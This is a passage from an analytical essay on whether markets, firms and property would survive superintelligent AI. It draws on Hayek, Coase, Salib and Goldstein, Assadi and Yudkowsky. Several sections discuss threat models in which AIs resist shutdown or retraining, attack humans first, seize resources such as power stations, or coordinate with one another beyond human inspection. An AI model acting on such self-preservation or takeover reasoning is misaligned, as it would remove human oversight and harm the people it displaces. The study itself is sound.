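The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that something can help with most goals without most agents pursuing it, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with similar scruples might respect ownership even when it would benefit from theft. As evidence that AIs can have such scruples, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and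 it refused. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable one would do, but the argument about multiple goals does not depend on it. Arbital also treats convergence as a claim about most possible goals, and says that it is not a forecast on its own. Builders might deliberately make agents with limited tasks that need few resources.

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, tested the idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results. If one option lets it do everything a second would and more, it is more likely than not to choose the first. This supports the prediction that agents will generally try to survive, since a surviving agent can match whatever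 would happen after its destruction by doing nothing.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one such an agent is likelier to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent remove any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome would take the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome would take the second, which gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore cannot say which option gives it more of the kind of power that would predict its choice.

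Tarsney concludes that the argument is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal. It may reveal little about agents in a world with many others, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. This is a problem for forecasting economic institutions, because contracts and prices matter most there.

### From chess to institutions

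Chess is an unusually easy case because it has a known goal, fixed rules and at most one winner. An economic institution is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour. Nobody knows what the participants will want after the Singularity or how many there will be.

The rules are not fixed either. Arbital notes that even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a computer in the real world. If it could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter and reach the internet, it might pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Participants in an economy regularly compete to change the rules, as North observed of people with bargaining power.

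Skill also predicts less when everyone has it. Elo's formula gives two equally rated players an expected score of 0.5 each, even if both are superhuman. If two superintelligences want the same deposit of iron, they cannot both get it. Starting positions matter too, and the same chess program can be a near-certain winner or a likely loser depending on the pieces it starts with. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and counts a pawn as worth roughly 200 points. It estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would be rated about 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it reliably, though the conversion from pieces to rating points is crude.

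Even agents with compatible aims may have several possible equilibria. Competent drivers who want to avoid crashes will all keep to the same side of the road, but their competence does not determine which side. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Two rivals in an arms race might both prefer to spend less, but neither gains by disarming alone. The prediction that no easy gains will remain therefore applies only to gains that one agent can take without help, or that several can secure through a reliable agreement that is easy to arrange. A single dominant power could remove any waste it recognised, though it would judge waste by its own goals.

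Predictions based on physical limits hold up better. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that any superintelligence will have to collect energy and carry it to where it is needed, probably through branching networks like today's power grids and pipelines. Knowledge has limits too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days are less accurate than historical averages. Small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow exponentially, so a superintelligence could extend such forecasts, but not indefinitely, and would still have to act under uncertainty.

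Resources would also remain scarce if some agents could always use more of them, as most of the goals in Arbital's examples imply. Someone or something would then have to decide which uses came first. If many agents had a say, they would need some rule for deciding, while a single power could decide without one.

The design of a particular contract or currency is much harder to predict, for the same reason the Florentine banker could not have described an index fund. People might not even recognise a good design if they saw it. In Arbital's example, someone in the eleventh century sees a sketch of an air conditioner and cannot tell that it would cool a house.

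AlphaZero offers some evidence that designs might stay familiar, since it taught itself chess and rediscovered openings that humans had played for centuries. But a commenter on the post pointed out that the pattern changes as the number of possible strategies grows from tic-tac-toe to chess to go. An economy allows far more strategies than go. Agents trading with one another might use a state's currency, claims on computing time, or something nobody has thought of. If they could track millions of exchange rates at once, they might not need a common currency.

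## Asking whether the problem an institution solves would remain

If resources stay scarce and many agents want them, something has to settle who uses what. To predict what that would be, a forecaster can start from economists' reasons for the institutions that settle it now. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib take the standard argument for an institution, list the conditions the argument depends on, and ask whether each would still hold after AI transforms the economy, industrial production explodes and civilisation spreads into space. If the conditions all hold, the institution should still be useful, but if one fails, they ask what could replace the institution.

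The method avoids Vinge's problem because using it doesn't require understanding a superior mind. An argument about trade that assumes only preferences and limited means applies to any agent that has both. But Goldstein and Salib use the method to recommend markets and democracy, and the hardest part is turning a recommendation into a forecast.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945) made the standard argument for prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He was answering economists who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy. Hayek objected that nobody could ever give the board all the information. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Individuals each hold small pieces of this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date.

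Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users use less tin or switch to substitutes, though few of them know which happened.

This argument assumes that the knowledge is hard to pass on and too plentiful for one mind to handle. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI could undermine both assumptions. Their model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Managers put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They put in more of it if they own their café, because they would then keep something if they fell out with headquarters. As long as this knowledge stays in the managers' heads, local ownership always produces more in the model.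 Once AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which directing the cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the value of extra effort by more than 60%.

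Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add a limit on attention. If headquarters can keep track of only K cafés out of N, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can follow ten of them, but about 1.2 is enough if it can follow all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect AI to bring larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

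They find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These companies took decisions away from their own store managers, but they still bought and sold at market prices. Walmart's headquarters used sales records to learn what people wanted, and those records show what shoppers chose at those prices. The cases are good evidence that easy access to information can centralise a firm, but they give little support to the idea that it can replace a market.

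Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why even an economy run entirely by AI might leave many decisions to local agents. One is signal delay, which already forces Mars rovers to act on their own. More importantly, machines add to the situations that a plan or contract would have to cover. A superhuman planner could probably have run the economy of 1945, but it would face an economy full of other superhuman minds, each producing new knowledge.

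### Could a planner find out what people want?

Goldstein and Salib's case against a planner rests on their view that computers could not replace prices for finding out what people want. That view is less secure than they suggest. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents, software that acts on someone's behalf, to make people's preferences much easier to find out. A house-hunting agent might notice that a buyer keeps favouring homes with large windows near parks, and point out a taste for light and greenery that they had never put into words. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild adds that people often have only a vague idea of their own preferences, and that early research suggests AI can help them work these out.

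However, knowing what someone likes doesn't tell a planner what they would give up for it. Almost everyone would like a bigger house near a park, but a price makes them weigh it against everything else the money could buy. A planner might estimate that trade-off from people's behaviour, but people who knew the estimate would determine their share would have a reason to exaggerate. Shahidi and colleagues expect something similar in markets, where shoppers' agents may hide information to get a better price. A superintelligence might see through human exaggeration, but it would have more trouble with agents as capable as itself, so the case for using prices to elicit information is strongest in a world of many comparable minds.

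Goldstein and Salib also argue that even an all-knowing planner would have nothing to gain by replacing markets. They rely on two theorems of welfare economics. The first is that a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The second is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, given the right starting distribution of wealth. If innovation had ended and information were no longer a problem, a benevolent superintelligence could not improve on an efficient market for everyone at once. At best it could reach the same outcome using fewer resources, and markets would also take very few resources to run in such a world.

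This shows only that the planner and the market would do equally well, so something else would decide which of them existed. The theorems also assume no market failures, so Goldstein and Salib consider the failures that seem most likely to matter. They argue that most harms to bystanders are local, that AI would make these harms easier to measure and tax, and that owners who live for millennia would take more care of the distant future. They compare the fear that whoever reaches space first will own it forever to Marx's predictions about capital. They reply that owners who hold out for a better deal encourage others to invent substitutes, and that democracies can break up companies that grow too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But a government can break up a company only if it is stronger than the company, so here the economic argument depends on an assumption about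 power.

Something like a price might exist even under a planner. Hayek thought that a single mind with all the facts would still need "rates of equivalence", numbers that summarise how much each scarce resource matters to the whole plan. Without them, it would have to rework the entire plan after every small change. A superintelligence that ran everything would probably attach such a number to a resource like tin. But nobody would pay or earn that amount, so the planner could compare uses of tin without a market.

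### Where the firm ends

Where prices coordinate production, it is strange that firms exist. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that workers usually change departments because a manager tells them to, not because a price has changed. He argued that firms exist because of transaction costs. For example, a buyer may want a long contract without yet knowing exactly what they will need. An employment contract lets the employer decide the details later, within agreed limits.

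Coase argued that managing becomes harder as a firm grows, which is why one giant firm does not do everything. Each extra task costs more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or in another firm.

Suppose a carmaker needs a door handle designed. Coordinating the work costs 8 inside the company and 10 with an outside designer, and the design work itself costs the same either way, so the carmaker does it in-house. Then AI makes both kinds of coordination much cheaper.

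| | Cost of organising inside | Cost of buying outside | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 10 | Inside |
| AI cuts inside costs by 90% and outside costs by 95% | 0.8 | 0.5 | Outside |
| AI cuts inside costs by 95% and outside costs by 90% | 0.4 | 1.0 | Inside |

Every cost in the lower two rows has fallen by at least 90%, yet the carmaker stops doing the work in one case and carries on in the other. To predict how firms will change, a forecaster therefore needs to know which cost will fall further, not just that coordination costs will fall. Coase gave the example of the telephone, which made it easier both to manage distant branches and to deal with distant suppliers. He observed that most inventions change both costs and that their effect on the size of firms depends on which changes more.

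Research on AI has mostly looked at one cost at a time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study how AI helps a headquarters manage more, and assume that contracts will still leave important things out. If AI could write and police nearly complete contracts, ownership would matter much less in their model. Shahidi and colleagues focus on the cost of using markets. They expect "significant shifts" in what firms make and what they buy, but do not say in which direction.

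As both costs shrink, small legal differences could also determine whether a firm does work itself or buys it from others. Coase pointed out that a sales tax falls on market transactions but not on the same transactions inside a firm. If buying outside costs 0.5 and organising inside costs 0.8, a tax of 0.4 on each purchase makes it cheaper to do the work inside. If the costs were 8 and 10, the same tax would change nothing. The size of firms in a highly automated economy might therefore depend on its tax code, which we can't predict from any theory of intelligence.

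### The Coasean singularity

Shahidi and colleagues named their chapter after Coase because much of the cost of using markets is human labour. AI agents could compare prices, haggle and police contracts cheaply and without getting tired. An agent could start negotiating with many landlords at once in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

Goldstein and Salib use the name for the extreme case, in which these costs approach zero. The Coase theorem, from his later work, would then apply. Suppose a factory earns 100 a day from a process whose smoke does 150 of damage to its neighbours. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the neighbours can pay it 120 to stop, and both sides gain. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory cannot afford to buy their consent. The smoke stops in both cases, and the law determines only who ends up richer. If all bargaining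 were this easy, people would agree to replace any wasteful arrangement, and the main economic question left would be who owned what at the start.

In the chapter itself, Shahidi and colleagues are much more cautious and leave open whether people would be better off overall. If AI makes it almost effortless to send a tailored job application, employers may receive so many that they find it harder to choose well. Sellers may respond to clever shopping agents with more confusing prices. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easy, but it largely failed to. One person could also use agents to pose as thousands of customers, so markets might have to spend more on checking identities.

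These costs can also persist after technology makes them avoidable, because some companies profit from them. Rothschild argues that large platforms could stop outside agents from communicating freely with the businesses they host. Customers would then find it hard to leave, and the platforms would keep their market power.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how markets would change if they continued, so it is not evidence that they will survive superintelligence. The chapter sets superintelligence aside in a footnote, and the assumptions listed in slides for a talk on the work include that people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them.

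Today's economy would not stay as it is even in the extreme case where markets work almost perfectly, because the same conditions would remove Coase's main reason for firms to exist.

### Having enough, and never having enough

The case for trade could fail for two opposite reasons. Everyone might have so much that nobody needs to trade, or agents might want ever more of the same thing, so that one can gain only if another loses.

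Goldstein and Salib doubt that there will be a "post-scarcity" society in which goods are so abundant that nobody has to choose between them. Even if there is a limit to how satisfied someone can be, they may keep approaching it without ever reaching it. Suppose a person with x units of goods has a satisfaction of 1 − 1/x. Each additional unit brings their satisfaction closer to 1, so they still have a reason to prefer one use of resources to another. The population may also grow along with production, in which case each person's share would grow more slowly than total production.

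The formula shows that scarcity could persist, but it might not matter much. Going from 10 units to 11 raises satisfaction by about 0.009, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 raises it by only about 0.000001. At some point the gain from a trade is smaller than the trouble of arranging it, so people might leave many goods unpriced that are still technically scarce.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives stronger reasons to expect scarcity. They expect the people in charge of a post-AGI world to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, but imagine wants that would absorb the extra wealth. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. Others might want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have, and no amount of production can give every rival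 the most.

The opposite worry is that wants like these could leave agents with no reason to trade. Suppose two agents divide 100 galaxies. Each values every galaxy equally, however many it already has, and does not care when it gets them. Economists call such preferences linear and non-discounting. Any galaxy one agent gains is worth as much to the other, so no swap can benefit both. They cannot gain from lending either, because neither is more impatient than the other.

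Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that gains from trade would be "especially unlikely", though Goldstein and Salib present their argument as ruling out any trade that benefits both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill stop short of that because two agents might agree on a use of resources that both value. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could jointly create beings that are blissful and wise. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a numerical example. One group wants to end the suffering of wild animals, and another wants to preserve nature. If each had an even chance of imposing its whole plan, worth 100 to it, each could expect 50. A compromise that removes the animals the preservers care about least might be worth 60 to each. Such compromises work only if the groups' aims are compatible. Two groups that want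 to devote the same resources to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other.

Goldstein and Salib themselves reply that the argument assumes a fixed total. Parts of the universe move permanently out of reach every year, so agents who expand sooner can use more of it. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Suppose each needs both technologies before it can expand, and can develop its own speciality in 10 years and the other technology in 30. Working alone, each would need 40 years to develop one after the other. If they specialise and exchange results, both can start expanding after 10 years, so both gain even though their preferences are linear.

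The reply works as long as each side has something to teach the other. If one civilisation could develop both technologies in a year, it would have no reason to wait ten years for its partner. Goldstein and Salib point out that a weaker partner can still gain from trade under comparative advantage, because the stronger one gains most by concentrating on what it does best. This is correct for work that agents can divide up, but the benefit might be too small to justify the trouble of trading. The gains from sharing inventions would also end once there was nothing left to discover, though Goldstein and Salib think this might never happen.

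People can also gain without new inventions, by jointly funding things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes people who can spend their resources either on something only they value or on something everyone values. Suppose a million people have one unit each. A unit spent on the private good is worth 1 to its owner, and a unit spent on the shared good is worth 0.001 to each person. If each person decides alone, each chooses the private good and gets 1. If they all fund the shared good, each gets 0.001 from each of a million units, or 1,000 in total.

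But each person would do better still by keeping their own unit and letting the others contribute, since they would lose 0.001 of the shared good and gain 1 of the private one. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 1. To get the gain from everyone contributing, they need an agreement that nobody can break, or an authority that can tax them. This supports contracts and governments more than prices, and it shows that trade could remain valuable while the ordinary marketplace became less important.

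### From useful to real

Goldstein and Salib apply the same test to democracy. They concede that pooling voters' judgements will matter less if technology makes individual predictions very accurate, but they think the other standard arguments for democracy will hold. Leaders who need the support of much of the population would still find it cheaper to provide public goods, which benefit everyone, than to buy off each supporter. The right to vote would still let elites credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth after the danger of revolt has passed. Elections would still help groups with conflicting values to compromise. They would also still remove bad rulers without bloodshed, which would matter more if rulers could live for thousands of years. The most obvious new threat is that anyone with enough computing power could create AI voters who share their views. Goldstein and Salib suggest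 capping the AI share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, probably through constitutional rules.

All these arguments are about which institutions would be useful. Using them to forecast assumes that useful institutions will come into being, which is the method's weak point. Coase found a version of this mistake in the work of the economist Maurice Dobb, who thought firms arose because an economy with many specialised producers needs something to coordinate them. Coase replied that prices already do that. The need for coordination therefore doesn't explain why firms in particular provide it.

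Other arrangements can also do part of what prices do. Shahidi and colleagues discuss the deferred acceptance algorithm, which matches people to jobs or partners. Each job-seeker applies to their first choice. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice, until nobody has another application to make. In the final matching, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches, and job-seekers gain nothing by lying about their preferences. Few markets use the method because people find ranking hundreds of options tedious, but an AI agent could do the ranking for them. The algorithm allocates scarce jobs and elicits preferences without wages adjusting to balance supply and demand.

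Hayek was more open to alternatives to the price system than his reputation suggests. He thought people had stumbled on it without understanding it, and might otherwise have developed a completely different kind of civilisation, perhaps one like a termite colony. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the existing system, especially people's freedom to choose their own pursuits and use their own knowledge. Superintelligent designers might create such an alternative, or might not care about that freedom.

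An institution that would benefit most people can also fail to appear because those who could create it would lose by doing so. The Soviet Union kept central planning for about sixty years, although markets would probably have made better use of its workers and factories. Its rulers could prevent people from trying markets on a large scale.

Coase's theory handles this problem better than most, because it describes a process by which useful institutions can come to exist. Business owners constantly experiment with doing more or less inside the firm, and they can go back to buying on the market if they organise work badly. Competition then rewards the cheaper arrangement. This would work after the Singularity only if agents were free to try new arrangements, able to refuse bad ones, and exposed to rivals who might do better. A world with many agents could meet those conditions, though a few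 entrenched companies could still prevent it. Under a single dominant power, an institution would exist only if that power found it useful.

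## Whether property would hold when the owners are weak

Coase's business owners can experiment with their firms because their property is safe from theft. Today the police and the courts provide most of that protection. A forecast about minds that no court could overrule needs an explanation of ownership that doesn't depend on courts, and preferably doesn't depend on human nature either.

An instinct for private wealth is unlikely to be the reason large modern societies protect it. People lived as hunter-gatherers for most of our species' history, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, quoted in the blogger Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, described hunter-gatherers' economic life as "socially enforced altruism". A skilled hunter who refused to share faced ridicule, then ostracism and occasionally murder.

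### Ownership without human nature

The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game to show how ownership could arise among animals with no concept of it. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4 points, such as a good nesting site. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury loses it 10 points. A "dove" makes threatening displays but backs down if the other attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so each averages −3. Two doves each get the prize half the time, so each averages 2.

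| | Payoff against a hawk | Payoff against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Hawks do well when rare and badly when common, so the population settles where both strategies do equally well, which happens when 40% play hawk. A hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

Now suppose every animal fights for a site if it got there first and leaves if it didn't. An animal that arrives first half the time averages 2, and neither animal gets hurt. An animal that breaks the rule does worse. One that always fights gets 4 when it is first and −3 when it is second, averaging 0.5. One that never fights averages 1, because it keeps only half of the sites it reaches first.

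"Respect whoever came first" is therefore an equilibrium. Machines as well as animals could reach it, because it requires only a prize, a risk of injury and a way to tell who came first. But the opposite rule, under which every owner gives way to every newcomer, also yields an average of 2, so we can't predict from the game which rule will take hold. Both rules require the harm from an injury to exceed the value of the prize. With a prize of 12, a newcomer who fights an owner averages (12 − 10)/2 = 1, which is better than leaving with nothing.

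The economist David Friedman's 1994 essay *A Positive Account of Property Rights* explains why people settle on particular boundaries and defend them even when little is at stake. Suppose two farmers, with no police to call, treat a stream as the border between them, and one starts using a metre of land on the far side. The metre alone isn't worth a fight, but the next metre looks just the same, so an owner who gives up the first has no obvious place to stop. That gives the owner a reason to fight for the first metre, and the neighbour, who can work this out, a reason to stay back. The stream works as a border because both farmers can see it and each knows that the other sees it. Friedman thought of property as a set of such mutually recognised stopping points, which people can hold to before any court exists.

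### When one side is much stronger

In both accounts the owner can hurt an intruder, which a human owner might be unable to do to a superintelligence. The owner's protection would then have to come from other agents. A strong agent will leave a weak owner's property alone only if

V − C < L

where V is the value of the prize, C is the cost of taking it and L is what the agent loses through others' reactions. If the prize is worth 100 and taking it costs 5, those reactions must cost the agent more than 95.

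Suppose the strong agent expects its future dealings with other AIs to be worth 2,000, and stealing would leave it 95 better off if those dealings were unaffected. If the theft makes the other AIs wary, the agent ends up worse off once those dealings shrink by more than 4.75%. If the dealings were worth only 200, they would have to shrink by almost half. The owner's protection therefore depends on how much the strong agent relies on third parties and how much they care about a theft from someone else.

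The sum also depends on who joins in. If ten AIs take the property together and nobody outside the group can punish them, L is zero and each of them gains 9.5.

Large holdings are in more danger than small ones, unless they are also harder to take. If the prize is worth 1,000 and still costs 5 to take, the agent would be deterred only if taking it shrank the agent's 2,000 worth of dealings by almost 50%. A modest pension would therefore be safer than title to a galaxy. *dos capital* doubts that anyone would respect private property at the scale of galaxies, and quotes Yudkowsky on the "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption" behind such forecasts.

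### Giving AIs something to lose

A weak owner might also be worth more as a trading partner than as a victim. Salib and Goldstein (2026) base their argument on this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it will want to shut down or retrain the AI it has, and the AI will want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players who can each either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other.

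| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The exact numbers are invented, and the result depends on how they rank. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first is a big advantage and that war is most destructive when both sides attack.

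A peace treaty would not solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to bring a case. Threats of punishment would not help much either, since an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to fear. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that ordinary courts can enforce, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than 5,000, the most it could get by attacking.

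This leaves out any preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein write that adding one would generally just increase the number of deals required, but that is true only if the preference is very weak. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before it, all future deals together are worth at most 3/0.001 = 3,000, so no number of them can outweigh 5,000. The discount has to be below 0.06% per deal. That allows a discount of about 20% a year for an agent that makes one deal a day, but less than 0.06% a year for an agent that makes one deal a year. A small chance after each deal that trade will end, perhaps because the other side attacks, has the same effect as a discount. The two sides also must not know which deal will be the last. If they did, each would have a reason to attack just before it, then just before the one before that, and so on back to the start.

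Even with enough patience, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. The trust needed for trade depends on how much trade is worth. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 to each side, just above the threshold, a player should trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 12,000 only 12.5%. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still control AIs without them. Humans would have to give something up to do this, so AIs would have a reason to believe the humans were sincere.

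Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. But everyone in these studies was human, and each side had something the other could keep buying.

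AIs' incentive to respect human property might not last long. Humans can sell them land and minerals only once, so the incentive lasts only if AIs go on wanting human work. That may depend on what AIs are short of. If they are short of computer chips, they could gain by paying humans to look after the servers, because humans don't run on chips. If they are short of energy, humans compete with them for it, and AIs would gain by seizing the power stations and letting people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could win a conflict while losing almost nothing, and had no use for human labour, would have no reason to keep the peace, whatever its legal rights.

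The rights might even help an AI reach that point, since it could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein propose rules against AIs improving themselves without human oversight. They also argue that if AIs were strong enough to threaten humans but not yet sure of winning, the rights would at worst delay a war that was coming anyway. This argument depends on their assumption that such AIs would attack if they had no rights. If some would have stayed peaceful, giving them the means to grow stronger could make people less safe.

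Their account of war also shows how property could survive as an institution even if humans lost most of their claims. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peace that gives them more. If instead the AIs have a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, they can expect 98% from fighting and would reject any settlement that left humans more than about 2%. A peace treaty, clear title and working courts could all still exist, but humans would already have signed away almost everything.

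### The fear of being next

Assadi argues that even if people did no work and lived entirely on income from land and shares, AIs would leave them alone, because AIs need to trust one another to respect property. Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because taking it would make everyone else fear for their own property, and work and invest less. If AIs earned wages and owned things, they would have the same reason to protect the system.

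In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview, Assadi gives the example of Russia after 1917. The Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war at the time accounts for some of the collapse. The bigger problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks took property from people who were using it to run farms and factories. Taking property from people who produce nothing might not reduce output at all.

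The interviewer, Daniel Filan, made much the same objection, that AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, and that any AI with a job would then feel safe. Assadi replied that AIs with jobs can't count on keeping them. If humans are the least capable group, followed by A, B and C AIs in rising order of ability, the A AIs will be as useless as the humans once better models arrive. They will then have only their savings, so they would be foolish to help establish a rule that the useless may be robbed.

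The most capable AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but they could still depend on others that do. Filan imagined them doing 60% of the work while weaker AIs did the other 40%. Assadi said the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay if the strong ones robbed the humans. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple work, in which case the strong AIs would soon have to build more of them. Both agreed that it is an open question whether valuable computers will be easy to destroy.

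All of this assumes that AIs own property. Filan asked why a company would pay to train an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi suggested that companies would train AIs to want to hand the money over, or that the law could give the company a share of what the AI earns. But a company that can make an AI hand over its wages can probably make it respect human property directly. Assadi expects the values of later AIs to drift, and thinks property would then protect people. The forecast therefore depends on a legal reform that AI companies have little commercial reason to ask for.

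### The case that AIs would leave humans out

*on owning galaxies* starts from the claim that property always rests on somebody's power to enforce it. A property title is an entry in a government database, and a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore it. If a chief executive had a superintelligence that obeyed nobody else, the board's legal right to dismiss that executive would mean little. Scott Alexander replies that people with a stake in the present order would build AIs to uphold it, but this is still an argument about who holds power. Several AIs might recognise one another's property because they would lose more by fighting, but humans would not be parties to the arrangement, and the AIs could ignore human claims as people ignore the territory that dogs mark.

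*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes that robbing humans would alarm other AIs. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. An AI could likewise take everything humans own without making other AIs think it would steal from them. In the earlier example, L would then be close to zero and the thief would keep the full 95.

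The supplement also suggests that AIs may have better ways of deciding whom to trust. They might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be readable, jointly build another AI to represent them, or even merge. Humans could not take part because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. This is a more serious problem for Assadi than the hen, because an AI that can look inside a trading partner and see whether it plans to steal doesn't need to judge that partner by how it treated humans.

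Assadi responds to the comparison with animals by arguing that people don't trade with ants mainly because nobody can explain an offer to an ant. If someone could, ants might do useful work such as cleaning pipes. AIs can talk to humans, who already understand ownership and wages. Assadi adds that Amazon doesn't steal from someone selling ice cream on a beach, despite being vastly more sophisticated. This shows that a gap in sophistication need not lead to theft. But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a government stronger than either, and the dispute is about what would happen without one.

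Filan raised the harder case of pigs, which seem to understand not wanting to die, yet people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect such a rule, and that most people have never considered that a stronger mind might one day judge them by how they treat animals, whereas AIs would always have the next generation of AIs in mind. Filan said that people who work on AI risk have considered this, and most of them still eat meat. That is only an impression of one professional group, but it suggests that the fear of being treated the same way by a stronger mind can be too weak to change behaviour.

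On reading minds, Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party to a jointly built AI could hide a back door in it. The supplement accepts that inspection may be difficult, so it suggests that AIs would redesign themselves. Both could be right at different times, because Assadi describes how AIs are built today and the supplement describes what much better engineers might build.

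They also disagree about where AIs would draw the line. In Friedman's account, a boundary holds if everyone can see it and expects others to stop there, and "AIs only" looks about as visible a boundary as a stream. Assadi expects AIs to differ so much that alliances would form with humans and AIs on both sides. Slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people, so Assadi thinks treating all AIs as property is the surest way to unite them against humans. Digital copies of human minds, if anyone makes them, would also blur the boundary.

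Both sides cite conquests as evidence. *on owning galaxies* cites the Aztecs, who had gold but could not defend it against Spain. Assadi replies that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that conquerors have usually left much property in place because it made the country easier to run. But those conquerors wanted subjects who would work and pay taxes, and Assadi's human shareholders would do no work. Assadi's closest example of complete dispossession is Tasmania, where British settlers and the islanders shared no legal system and the technological gap was enormous. Assadi accepts that the gap between AIs and humans will probably become that large one day, so the hope of a different outcome depends on the two having shared a property system for a long time beforehand.

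### Facts that would decide it

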